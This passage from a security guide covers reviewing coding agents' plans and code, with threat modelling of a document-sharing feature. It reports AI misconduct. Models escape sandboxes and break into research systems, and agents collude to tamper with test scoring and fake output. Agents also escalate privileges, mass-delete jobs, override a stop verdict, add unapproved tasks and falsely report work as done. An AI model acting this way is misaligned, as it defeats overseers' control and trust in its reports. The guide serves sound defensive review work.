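Enforced limits can fail as well. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat on the tests, and that 700 joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, they most often joined to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. OpenAI concluded that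 the causes included a tendency to cheat, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, and gaps in its safeguards. It was not running its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning on these tests, and it estimates that its current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has since required such monitoring for more of its research and begun building more isolated sandboxes.

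The main model was unreleased and ran with reduced safeguards on tasks that required it to attack software, so the incident gives little indication of how often an ordinary coding agent would try to escape a sandbox. OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure in these tests by a factor of more than 100. But the sandbox had unknown flaws even though OpenAI had tested it beforehand. A team that relies on a sandbox also needs narrow credentials and a way to detect when an agent gets out.

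### A clean diff can hide unsafe conduct

Suppose the old test code did reach the live database, deleted several customers' records to get a clean start, and then passed every test. The diff would show none of this, because a diff leaves out the commands that ran, the files the agent read, the network connections it made and any temporary files it later deleted.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, and a diff might not have shown any of them. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to shut down processes across about two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs still in progress. A third was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control.

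To check what an agent did, a reviewer needs a record of its actions. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes logs of users' requests, approval decisions, tool results, and network connections that the software allowed or blocked. Ordinary security logs might show that a process started or a file changed, while these logs can help explain why. When a security alert involves Codex, an AI system examines the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. Codex leaves this kind of log export off by default, so developers have to turn it on.

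The agent should not be able to alter the record. In the July incident, more than 7% of the transcripts METR investigators examined contained command output that agents had deliberately faked. The examples Greenblatt reports were easy to spot, and the investigators did not see agents successfully rewrite the original transcripts. Even so, a log the agent can't edit, or a separate record from the database or network, is better evidence than the agent's own account.

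### What to ask about access and reversal

Reviewers can find damage in logs only after it has happened, so they should ask about access while reading the plan. Soldani considers a plan ready for approval only when it identifies every file or system that will change, any effects outside the project, and a way to recover. For each step, reviewers should also ask which credential the agent will use and what else that credential allows.

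A fuller version of the invoice feature might also change the live database and announce the new page to customers. The answers could look like this:

| Step | Access needed | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the invoice handler | Write access to the project folder | Restore the previous version |
| Run the tests | A password for the test database only | Rebuild the test database |
| Add a column to the live invoice table | A temporary database credential for that change | Run a reversal script that someone has already tried on a copy |
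| Email customers about the new page | Permission to send through the email service | Impossible once sent, so a person should approve the final message and recipients |

"Restore from backup" is a weak answer if nobody has tested the backup or if restoring it would erase a day's orders. Soldani notes that stopping the agent leaves completed file changes in place and cannot undo an action that has already affected an outside system. If a secret leaks, someone has to cancel the credential and issue a new one, even if the message containing it is deleted.

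A plan may describe an irreversible step in ordinary words such as "deploy", "clean up" or "migrate". Reviewers can check for the actions on auto mode's default block list, which includes production deployments and database migrations, mass deletion of cloud storage, new access permissions, and changes that disable a security test. If the plan includes one of these, the agent should stop for separate approval immediately before that step, when the person can check the exact command and its target. If the plan doesn't need access to production, the developer should remove that access before approving the plan.

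## How to check a security-sensitive plan step by step

Threat modelling is a set of methods for working out how someone could abuse a system, ideally before anyone builds it. OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project* groups the methods under four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job. A plan for a new feature mostly covers what the team is working on, so the reviewer usually has to ask what can go wrong.

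A reviewer can check a security-sensitive plan in eight steps, which combine the method in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* with OWASP's advice on authorisation.

### An example plan

In this invented illustration, a service stores documents for many separate companies, including the bakery where Maria works and the garage. Employees can open a document if someone at their company has given them access. A company can also invite people from elsewhere as guests, who may view particular documents. Maria wants to send a supplier contract to the bakery's accountant, who has no account. A developer asks an agent to add shareable links, and the agent proposes this plan:

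1. Add a `share_links` table that stores the document, the link's creator, a random token (the secret code in the link) and an expiry date 30 days ahead.
2. Add a "Create link" button. Before saving a link, require a login and check `can_view(request, document)`.
3. Extend `can_view` to accept requests that carry a valid token, so that the existing document page works for recipients.
4. Use the existing `/files/{file_id}` route for downloads.
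5. Cache successful link checks for 24 hours to reduce database load.
6. Test that a user can create a link, that a recipient can open and download the document, that an expired link shows an error, and that a logged-out visitor can't create a link.
7. Run the database migration and deploy. To roll back, redeploy the previous version.

Every document page already calls the function `can_view` to decide whether to show a document. Most of the plan's items are unsafe as written, but a busy developer could easily approve it because it has a login check, random tokens, an expiry date, tests and a way to undo the change.

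### Step 1: List the people, the assets and the ways in

OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* advises designers to list the types of user, the resources and the operations, and decide what each type of user must be able to do with each resource. The agent's plan includes only a link creator and a recipient. A fuller list would include the bakery's administrator, former employees, guests from other companies, and anyone the accountant forwards the link to. Forwarding may be acceptable for a price list but not for a payroll file. If it isn't, recipients will have to prove who they are, which is a different feature.

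The assets are the document, its comments and earlier versions, and the link, because anyone who has it can use it. The entry points are the "Create link" button, the document page and the download route.

The download route is the first serious problem. The accountant has no login, so the route will either reject the accountant's request or send the file without checking who requested it. The reviewer reads the code and finds that the route sends a file to anyone who supplies its long random identifier. Until now, those identifiers appeared only on pages restricted to people with permission. The new feature would give them to outsiders, and a recipient who saved the download address could keep using it after the link expired.

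OWASP warns that hard-to-guess identifiers are generally not enough by themselves. The server should check access to the specific object on every request, and stored files need the same protection as database records. The agent must change the plan so that downloads go through the same access check as the document page.

### Step 2: Draw the boundaries the change crosses

Microsoft recommends a data flow diagram, which shows how data moves between people, programs and storage, often with dashed lines where the level of trust changes. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an early article on the method, allows other drawings as long as the reviewer breaks the system into parts and examines each one. A pencil sketch is enough here. The link feature crosses the lines between the public internet and the service, between the service and its file store, and between one company and another. The reviewer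 looks for a check at each line.

The plan relies on `can_view` to enforce the boundary between companies. Suppose Omar, who works at the garage, is a guest on one of the bakery's documents, an agreement about a shared car park. He can view it, so under this plan he can also create a link that shares it with anyone. The agent has treated permission to read as permission to share. The service needs a separate sharing permission that guests don't get.

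### Step 3: Write the authorisation rule as a condition

Gaps that are hard to see in a paragraph often become obvious when the reviewer writes the rule as a condition. The plan's rule for opening a link comes down to this:

```
allow if the token matches a saved link
     and the link has not expired
```

The service checks Maria's permission only once, when she creates the link. If the bakery dismisses her and she has kept a link to the contract, she can read it without logging in for up to 30 days. The link also keeps working if the bakery moves her to another team or decides to stop sharing documents outside the company. OWASP's *Developer Guide* requires applications to be able to end a user's session when authorisation ceases, and the service needs to be able to revoke links in the same way.

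Whether every link should stop working when its creator leaves is a business decision, because customers may still need a document that a former employee sent them. In this example, the product owner decides that the links should all stop working, and that a colleague can issue new ones.

A job title alone is too crude a condition. For example, "Editors may share documents" doesn't specify which company's documents they may share. OWASP generally prefers rules based on attributes and relationships, such as whether the user belongs to the company that owns the document, and considers rules based only on roles a poor fit for services shared by separate organisations.

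### Step 4: Ask for the evidence behind each assumption

For each assumption, the reviewer should ask which file, function or test supports it. If none does, the reviewer should ask what would happen if the assumption were false.

| Assumption | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `can_view` refuses an employee whom the company has removed | The function's code and an existing test | True |
| Nobody can guess a token | The plan promises a "random" token but gives no length or method | The agent must specify both |
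| Only people who receive the link will have the token | None | False, because the server's logs record full web addresses |
| Every customer allows documents to leave the company | None in the code | Someone must ask the people who manage customer contracts |

The logging problem would let anyone who can read the logs, including support staff who have no access to customers' files, open the shared documents. The agent should keep tokens out of the logs and identify each link by a number that can't be used to open the document.

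Some assumptions are so familiar that nobody writes them down. One of Microsoft's examples is that every logged-in user has good intentions. Once the reviewer drops that assumption, they can see that Maria's departure and Omar's guest account are both problems.

### Step 5: Ask what must stay impossible

A feature request describes what people should be able to do. The reviewer now writes down what they must not be able to do, and tries to make each forbidden thing happen using only what the plan provides. For the link, the list could start with these:

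- A link to one document must not open another.
- A recipient must not see the comments or earlier versions.
- A recipient must not be able to extend their own access.

The plan breaks the second rule because the comment and version pages also call `can_view`, which would now accept a token. It breaks the third through two items that look reasonable separately, because the "Create link" button also calls `can_view`. An employee of the garage who receives a link to a bakery document can log in with their own account, present the token and create a new link. By repeating this every few weeks, they can keep access for as long as they like.

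OWASP recommends a single site-wide component for checking access, which seems to support extending `can_view`. But that component must distinguish between operations, because reading a document through a link and sharing it require different permissions. The revised plan should keep both checks in the central component but separate them.

STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft developed, can remind reviewers of other dangers. Each letter stands for a kind of threat:

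| Kind of threat | Question about the link | Problem in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing, or pretending to be someone else | Can an outsider forge a token? | The plan doesn't specify the token's length |
| Tampering, or changing data without permission | Can a recipient change the document or the expiry date? | None found |
| Repudiation, or denying an action | Can the bakery find out when someone used a link? | The service records who created a link but not its use |
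| Information disclosure | Does the page reveal anything besides the document? | Comments and earlier versions |
| Denial of service, or making the system unavailable | Can someone overload the service with new links or downloads? | No limit on either |
| Elevation of privilege, or gaining extra permissions | Can a recipient turn reading into sharing? | Yes, by creating a fresh link |

Microsoft considers STRIDE useful for beginners but warns that it may miss design flaws a reviewer would find only by thinking like an attacker. For example, the table has no row for a dismissed employee, so a reviewer would have to think of that case before they could file it under information disclosure.

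For each threat a reviewer finds, Microsoft advises recording who the attacker is, what they need beforehand, what they do and what harm follows. The comment "Links may be insecure" gives the agent little detail to act on. A better comment is: "An employee of another company who holds a valid link can use it to create new links, and so keep reading the document after the owner meant access to end."

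### Step 6: Follow the change through errors, expiry, revocation and retries

Most plans describe what happens when everything works. The reviewer should also check what happens when a user makes a mistake. If Maria realises five minutes after sending the link that she has shared the wrong document, this plan gives her no way to turn the link off.

Even if the agent adds an "off" button, the cache would let a link keep working after it is turned off. If the accountant opens the link at 9:00, the service stores the successful check for 24 hours. Maria turns the link off at 9:05, but the accountant can keep opening the document until 9:00 the next morning. A link that expires at noon could also keep working past noon. The simplest fix is to check the database on every request. If the agent objects that this will be slow, the reviewer can ask for a measurement, since looking up one token is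 normally fast.

The plan also leaves out what happens if the database is unavailable. A developer trying to keep the site running might let people in based on an old cached answer, but OWASP advises that an application deny all access if it can't read its security configuration. When someone opens the link, the service should show an error and refuse the document until it can complete the check.

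Retries can also create active links that the user doesn't know about. Suppose Maria clicks "Create link" and her connection drops after the server has saved the link but before her browser receives it. The browser sends the request again, and the server creates a second link. Maria sees only the second one. When she turns it off, the first remains active, and she doesn't know to turn that one off even if its token has leaked. The server should recognise the repeated request and return the original link, and the document page should list every active link.

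### Step 7: Check scope, migration and rollback

The change to `can_view` is also a scope problem. Every document page depends on that function, so a mistake in the link feature could expose documents that nobody has shared. The revised plan should leave the function's existing behaviour unchanged. Soldani expects a complete plan to list what the change excludes and which decisions a person still has to make, and this plan lists neither. Sensible exclusions would be links to whole folders, editing through a link, and changes to guest accounts.

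The migration is low-risk because it only adds a table. Fixing the download route is riskier because other features may depend on its lack of a check. For instance, the service's notification emails might use the route to load images. The agent should search for everything that uses the route before changing it.

Redeploying the previous version would restore the unchecked download route, and any file addresses that recipients had saved would work again. The team should therefore fix the route first, in a separate change that stays in place even if the team has to remove the links. The team also needs a switch that turns off all links at once.

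Restoring a backup can also undo a revocation. If the team restores last night's database, every link that someone turned off this morning becomes active again. After a restore, the links should stay off until their owners confirm them.

Splitting the work is sensible, but the reviewer must also check what the parts do together. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) reports that some vulnerabilities at Airbnb could not be attributed to a single pull request. In one pattern it describes, a pull request adds vulnerable code behind a switch that keeps it off, and a later one turns the switch on. A reviewer who sees only the second change may think it is harmless.

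### Step 8: Decide what will count as done

The reviewer can now replace the plan's two-line rule with a fuller one:

```
A user may create a link if
    the user is logged in and the account is active
    and the user belongs to the company that owns the document
    and the user has permission to share this document
    and the company allows external links

A request may read or download a document through a link if
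    the token belongs to a link for this document
    and the link has not expired and nobody has turned it off
    and the document still exists
    and the link's creator still meets every condition above,
        except that the creator need not be logged in

In every other case, or if any check cannot finish, refuse.
```

The service must apply the second rule to every request, including downloads. A link gives access only to the current version of the document, without its comments.

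The acceptance criteria turn this rule into results that someone can check:

- Until the link expires, the accountant can open and download the contract without an account.
- Omar can view the car park agreement as a guest but cannot create a link to it.
- After an administrator removes Maria, the next request through any of her links fails, on both the page and the download route.
- After someone turns off a link, the next request through it fails.
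- A recipient cannot use a token to read comments, earlier versions or another document, or to create a link.
- If the service cannot reach the link database, it refuses the request.
- Sending the same creation request twice produces one link.
- The logs show who created or turned off a link and when someone used it, but never contain its token.
- Someone has tried both the "all links off" switch and a restore from backup on a copy of the system.

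Only the first criterion resembles the agent's original tests, which mostly checked that sharing works. OWASP recommends writing tests for the permissions agreed during design, but says these tests catch the easier problems and don't replace testing by a skilled attacker. Choosing which combinations of these conditions to test is a separate task. OWASP also says every AI-assisted change should have a human owner, so the plan should name the person who will decide whether the evidence is good enough.

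### How well these methods find flaws

Reviewers who use STRIDE are usually right about the threats they report but overlook many others. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen asked 41 computer science students in ten teams to examine the design of a digital publishing system that had almost no security controls. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were valid, but the teams found only 36% of the threats that applied to the design. Finding one valid threat took about 33 minutes. In a third year, 16 more students examined a version with controls for authentication and authorisation, and found 31% of the threats that applied to it.

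One student team found 53 threats and overlooked two, while another found eight and overlooked 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more, and the students didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. A reviewer who feels confident after finishing the checklist may therefore still have missed many threats.

The participants were students working without software tools, so experienced reviewers might do better. The researchers also measured the teams against STRIDE's catalogue of threats, which includes many that may never matter in practice. A later experiment, *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), did not count overlooked threats, so it does not show whether other groups miss as many.

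*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tested two threat-modelling tools on two applications with a total of 70 known vulnerabilities. The tools received diagrams and descriptions of the applications but no code, which makes the task fairly similar to plan review. An expert then judged whether any threat in a tool's output described each vulnerability or the condition that made it possible. Microsoft's rule-based tool covered 39 of the 70 and did not flag a missing ownership check like the one on the invoice page. The researchers' own tool, which uses GPT-5, covered 65.

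This suggests that reviewers can anticipate many vulnerabilities from a design alone. But the scoring was generous. It didn't penalize a tool for listing threats that matched no known flaw, and a general warning could count as covering a specific flaw. The score of 65 also used the combined results of two differently prompted versions on the larger application. Together they covered 58 of its 63 vulnerabilities, compared with 54 and 52 separately. This is some reason to have a second reviewer work independently before the two compare notes.

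Precise questions seem to help, at least when the reviewer is an AI model. In *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (2026), models reviewed a design for cryptographic hardware. When simply asked for a review, they found one missing check in three of six sessions and another in one of six. With a more pointed prompt, they found both in all six. However, that prompt included claims about the design that pointed to the faulty parts, so it gave away some of the answer. Asking about the right component is also not always enough. When the researchers planted new flaws and told the models which part to examine, the models found the flaw in all 20 sessions for one part but in only three of 20 for another.

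The best evidence from working organisations is about a different method, threat modelling. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught it to 25 people who defend New York City's computer systems. Within 120 days, defences the participants designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts, and the team had fixed three previously unknown server vulnerabilities. The study had no comparison group, so some of this might have happened anyway. The participants were also protecting systems already in use, rather than reviewing software plans.

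None of these studies tested people reviewing a coding agent's plan, and nobody has measured how many flaws the eight steps catch. The reason to use the steps is that reviewers can often see from a design that permissions are missing or rules are unstated.

### What plan review cannot settle

Some facts that determine whether a plan is safe are not in the code or its documentation. One developer told Felder and colleagues that certain constraints existed only "in someone's head". In the document service, a salesperson may have promised the garage that its files would never leave the company. The agent can't find that promise by searching the code, and a developer who has never seen the contract won't notice that the plan omits it. The reviewer's only option is to identify who would know about such constraints and ask them before approving the plan.

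Other problems appear only when the system runs. The company might use an outside network that keeps copies of popular files close to users. Even if the agent removes its own 24-hour cache, that network could keep serving the contract after Maria turns off the link. Timing is also hard to judge from a plan. If Maria turns off the link in the same fraction of a second as the accountant opens it, the result depends on how the database handles the two requests. The plan can specify the desired result, but someone has to test the running system to check it.

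The agent can also make a mistake while carrying out a good plan. It might write "or" where the rule has "and", or compare the document's company with the wrong field. Such errors reach live systems. When Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri collected confirmed vulnerabilities from Airbnb's outside researchers, hired testers and own engineers, authorisation problems were substantially over-represented. They attribute this partly to how those groups look for flaws, so authorisation errors may not be the most common kind, but these errors often go unnoticed until someone looks for them.

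### How much effort to spend

Eight steps would be excessive for most changes. The ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed often sent small changes straight to an agent, and planned more carefully for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components. For security, the most useful things to consider are who gains access, how many other features depend on the code, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. The document service might divide its work like this:

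| Change | Suitable review |
|---|---|
| Reword a button | Read the diff |
| Add a document's size to its existing page | Confirm that the existing access check still applies |
| Let employees download several documents at once | Write the rule, list what must stay impossible, and ask what happens if access to one document ends |
| Add links for people without accounts | All eight steps, with a second reviewer |
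| Replace `can_view` throughout the service | All eight steps, a meeting with a security specialist, and a gradual release |

If time is short, the reviewer should start with the worst possible outcome instead of going through the whole diagram. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared a team using ordinary STRIDE with a team using a variant that concentrates on the most serious risks. The teams documented almost the same number of valid threats, 12 and 13, but the variant team found eight high-priority threats and the other found four. Only one team used each method, so the difference could reflect the people as much as the method. For the link feature, the worst outcome is probably a stranger reading another company's confidential files, so the download route and the change to `can_view` deserve attention before the wording of the expiry message.

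For larger changes, Microsoft suggests a meeting of at least two hours with developers, testers, security specialists and someone who can weigh risks against business goals. The group usually spends the first hour understanding the system. An agent can shorten this by preparing a diagram and a list of entry points beforehand, provided somebody checks them against the code.

Making such meetings compulsory for every change could backfire. Sion, Verreydt and Yskout (2023), in *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 practitioners at seven organisations. Many thought threat modelling worked best when developers saw its value for themselves, and one warned that people lose enthusiasm once managers force it on them. The organisations also struggled to extend the practice to more teams and follow up on what they found. A team with limited time may do better to reserve the full procedure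 for changes like the shareable link and turn each problem it finds into a criterion that can block the merge.

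## Whether the code follows the approved plan

After a developer approves a plan with criteria like those for the shareable links, someone still has to check whether the agent met them. An agent can leave out part of the plan, make changes that weren't in it, or claim to have finished work that it didn't. Researchers have measured each of these problems, though mostly on ordinary bugs and features rather than access rules.

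### How closely agents follow a plan's steps

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work on a codebase. In these runs, four models tried to fix real bugs from open-source projects. The standard plan given to them was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. Seven variations removed the plan, dropped a phase, added one, changed the order, or repeated the standard plan every five steps.

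To measure compliance, the researchers labelled each action with the phase it belonged to and calculated three fractions. Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run at all. Order is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned sequence, divided by the number of planned phases. Fidelity drops below 1 if the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't include. The overall score is their geometric mean:

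```
compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

An agent that navigates, patches and submits without reproducing the bug or validating the patch scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or about 0.63 overall.

The models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small kept the phases in order but added extra work, while DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often skipped phases. GPT-5 mini tended not to reproduce the easier bugs. When the plan put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway, which was sensible because a test that fails before the fix confirms that the bug exists. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using compliance as a signal of how a run is going, not as a goal.

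Still, all four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan, and the two DeepSeek models did much worse. Repeating the plan every five steps raised every model's success rate, although compliance clearly improved only for DeepSeek-V3. Repetition probably helps because a long run fills up with error messages and file contents, which draw the model's attention away from the original instructions. A developer could similarly try having the agent reread the access rules before each phase of the work.

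An incomplete plan was worse than no plan for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which reproduced bugs more consistently without a plan than with one that omitted only the reproduction phase. They seem to have treated the omission as a sign that the step was unnecessary. A similar effect may explain why Deng and colleagues' detailed technical prompts brought back more flaws.

However, some of the harm had little to do with the plan's advice. With the reproduction phase removed, DeepSeek-R1 wrote badly formatted commands in 349 cases, and many runs ended because the software could not execute the commands. Each model also fixed some bugs only when it worked without the standard plan, often because the plan led it to write a faulty reproduction test and then struggle to pass it.

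These plans were generic workflows that nobody had reviewed, and the four models are well behind today's best. The score also covers only the kinds of work an agent did, so an agent could get a perfect 1 while building an invoice page that shows every customer's invoices.

The ANCHOR benchmark comes closer to testing specific commitments. It sets constraints such as which files an agent may change and which checks it must run. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) reports that the best system satisfied 70.1% of the individual constraints, but only 19.0% of tasks passed every scored item. A reviewer should therefore expect the code to miss at least one commitment when a plan contains many.

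### The Waypoint study

Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved plans with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the result later or could easily reverse it. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the code line by line. Another barely read the finished code because they had "already" seen it in the plan. That is risky, since a third practitioner had watched an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out.

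Waypoint, which Felder and colleagues built in response, labels each important assumption by its source: evidence the agent has seen in the code, a named outside source, a check the agent will run later, or no support at all. If the evidence is in the code, the agent names the file and function. Otherwise, it must link the assumption to a later check or state what happens if the assumption is false. In the invoice plan, "the existing login check already protects invoice pages" would need a file and function reference, a link to a later check, or a statement of the consequences if it is false.

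Each phase of a Waypoint plan ends with yes-or-no acceptance checks. If the agent can run a check, the plan gives the command and the expected result. Only a person can close a check that needs human judgement, such as whether a page looks right. Reviewers can comment on individual sentences, reject assumptions, edit the text or add checks, and the tool keeps every reviewed version. After approval, the agent works through the checks and attaches evidence, such as a command and its output, to each one it marks complete.

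Sixteen developers then tried the tool on Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them had worked on. Each planned two features: a trash folder for restoring deleted bookmarks, and a way to arrange bookmarks by hand within a list. They used Waypoint for one feature and the native plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. Afterwards, agents carried out all 32 accepted plans without human help.

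| Measure | Waypoint | Native plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise a plan | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Requests for tests, checks or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Requests to correct or add software behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan, out of 5 | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Traced commitments that the agent followed | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |
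| Average number of test cases the agent added | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Average time and cost to write the code | 21.7 minutes, $4.15 | 15.0 minutes, $3.29 |

Developers spent more than twice as long on review with Waypoint, partly because they had to wait for the agent to revise the plan, and they asked for much more verification. They did not do significantly better on a three-question quiz about the plan and the codebase, but they were more willing to let the agent proceed, and 15 of the 16 thought Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do. A short quiz with 16 people could miss a real improvement, but a team should not take a reviewer's confidence as proof that they understood the plan.

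All 32 runs passed all of the researchers' tests for their features, as did 16 comparison runs without a plan. But one run from a native plan stopped after the server work, leaving out the planned changes to the website and mobile app. Its code also failed type checking, an automatic check that the parts of a program fit together. The tests covered the database and server functions but not the screens, so anyone relying on them alone would have accepted an incomplete feature.

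Felder and colleagues took the requests that participants had made during review and kept the 51 that had entered an accepted plan and that they could assess. To check whether the agent followed each of these commitments, they examined the changed files, the agent's recorded actions and the test results. Agents followed 94% of the commitments from Waypoint plans and 61% of those from native plans.

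Six of the seven broken commitments in the native plans concerned checking the work, with agents skipping planned tests, final checks or step-by-step delivery. One developer had asked the agent to finish by comparing the result with every requirement in the original request. The plan included this comparison, but it appears in the session log only where the agent repeated the plan.

The seventh concerned the structure of the code. The plan was to build one shared component for reading bookmarks, so that the agent would not have to change 83 places separately. The agent built the component, used it in one place, and added separate filters across 34 files. In access-control code this would be a serious departure even if every filter worked, because a developer adding a page later could easily forget the filter.

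The Waypoint code broke two of the plan's commitments. It had no screen for restoring bookmarks, and it ordered a list in a way the plan had explicitly ruled out.

These results do not establish that reviewing plans in Waypoint makes agents follow them more closely. The two sets of commitments differed in size and content, and all 51 came from 13 people. Waypoint also gave the agents extra instructions while they wrote the code, such as to record evidence, and these could explain much of the difference. The tool's designers judged the outcomes, and most participants had five years' experience or less. Neither feature was a security change, although the tests covered some authorisation. A team building the invoice page has good reason to copy the acceptance checks, but it cannot assume that an agent will follow 94% of its access rules.

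The completion records may be the most useful part to copy, because a reviewer who doubts a result can rerun the recorded command, which a checkmark alone would not allow. Agents marked 161 of the 210 criteria in the Waypoint plans complete with evidence and left the other 49 for a person. No participant inspected the agents' marks, so the study did not measure how many were correct.

### Changes that serve no commitment

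A reviewer who only checks that the planned work was done will miss changes that nobody requested. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, looked for such changes in 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with 18 models. They divided each finished change into blocks, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. On average, 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded on a set of Python bug fixes, and about 20% were unneeded on longer tasks, mostly new features.

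Agents are not clearly worse than people here. By the same measure, about 14% of the code blocks in developers' bug fixes were unneeded, as were about 21% in their code for the longer tasks. Developers did better than agents on the bug fixes under a stricter measure that also compared how the programs behaved.

Reviewers cannot safely skip the extra code, because 89% of the unneeded blocks the researchers probed changed what the program did. For example, some raised or hid an error for inputs similar to those in the task. A diff's length is a poor guide to how much unneeded code it contains. The typical model changed more than twice as many lines as the developer did, but most of its extra edits in bug fixes were to tests and documentation.

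"Unneeded" here means only that the tests passed without the code. Suppose an agent adds the ownership comparison to the invoice handler, but the test data contains just one company. The tests would still pass without the comparison, so this method would label the most important line in the change unneeded. Goel and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the agent's own tests and the project's existing ones to clean up code automatically. The cleanup removed 67.3% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed. Most of those implemented behaviour that the available tests did not exercise. A reviewer should ask what an unexplained block near a security boundary is for before anyone deletes it.

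Listing what is out of scope may prevent some unrequested actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studied agents that did things like deleting unrelated files during harmless tasks. In a pilot with 76 pairs of scenarios, summarised by Abdo and Brom, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never exceeded the request when the prompt ended with a list of what was allowed and what was out of scope. Without that list, it did so in 17.1% of runs. Qu and colleagues worry that such a list makes for a bad test because the agent can match its actions to the text without working out the limits for itself, but that is a good reason to include one in a plan.

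Abdo and Brom tried to enforce scope by having a lead agent give a second agent each task with a list of the files it could change. After each group of tasks, the lead agent checked whether any other files had changed. The lead agent flagged 11 of 247 checks across nine features in seven projects. The projects produced books and a research paper as well as software. Six of the changes came from a program that synchronised files with the cloud, and only one came from the second agent acting on its own initiative.

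This is less reassuring than it sounds because the lead agent both ran the checks and judged them. The rules required it to stop after any undeclared change, yet the check stopped the work in only four of the 11 cases. In one of the others, the lead agent recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The stop survived in the log only because the script edited the wrong row. The lead agent had also treated an ambiguous reply from the researchers as consent to add four tasks to an approved list. A reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them, but the lead agent edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes without asking.

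The study is small, and its authors designed the workflow and were the only people who used it. But a simple remedy is to have a script outside the agent's control compare the changed files with the approved list and block the merge if they differ.

### Comparing the agent's report with the log

A finished task usually leaves a plan, a final report and a log of actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) treats these as separate records, because the agent wrote the plan and the report, while the log contains the actions it took. A match between the report and the plan is therefore weak evidence that the agent followed the plan.

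Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' records. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. They also classified 339 disputed claims from cases where an agent admitted a mistake after a user challenged it. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

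Often the agent had done real work before giving an inaccurate report. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the code to the wrong place. The changes reached the pull request only after the user questioned the report. Another agent reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy" after a fix, but the health check result came from the previous version.

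A third case resembles an access-control flaw. The agent had to keep certain saved sessions out of a list. It wrote a filter, and the tests passed. Under one condition, however, the program returned early without gathering the information the filter needed, so the filter did nothing. A reviewer who found the filter in the diff could easily have marked the commitment as met. To avoid this mistake, the reviewer has to follow the request through the program and confirm that it always reaches the check.

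Agents' reports of failure seem more trustworthy than their reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, researchers found nine final reports that conflicted with the records. In all nine, the agent claimed to have completed the task. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. These numbers are small, but they suggest checking claims of completion first.

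A passing check can also test less than its name implies. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose checks of a connection to an online service passed because they reused saved responses. The agent had never contacted the live service. The invoice tests could mislead in the same way if they replaced the real login system with a stand-in that accepts everyone.

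Comparing a report with a long log takes time, and software can do part of it. Yang and colleagues built an AI checker that looks for the patterns they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in a sample of reports, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 60% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

### Tracing commitments through to results

A reviewer can combine these checks into one procedure:

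1. Save the approved version of the plan where the agent can't edit it, and number its commitments.
2. For each commitment, find the code that carries it out, and follow a request through the program to confirm that it reaches that code.
3. Find a test that would fail if the agent had left the commitment out. For an access rule, this is usually a negative test.
4. Run the test on the exact version that the team will merge, or confirm that an automatic system did so.
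5. Go through the diff in the other direction and ask which commitment each changed block serves.
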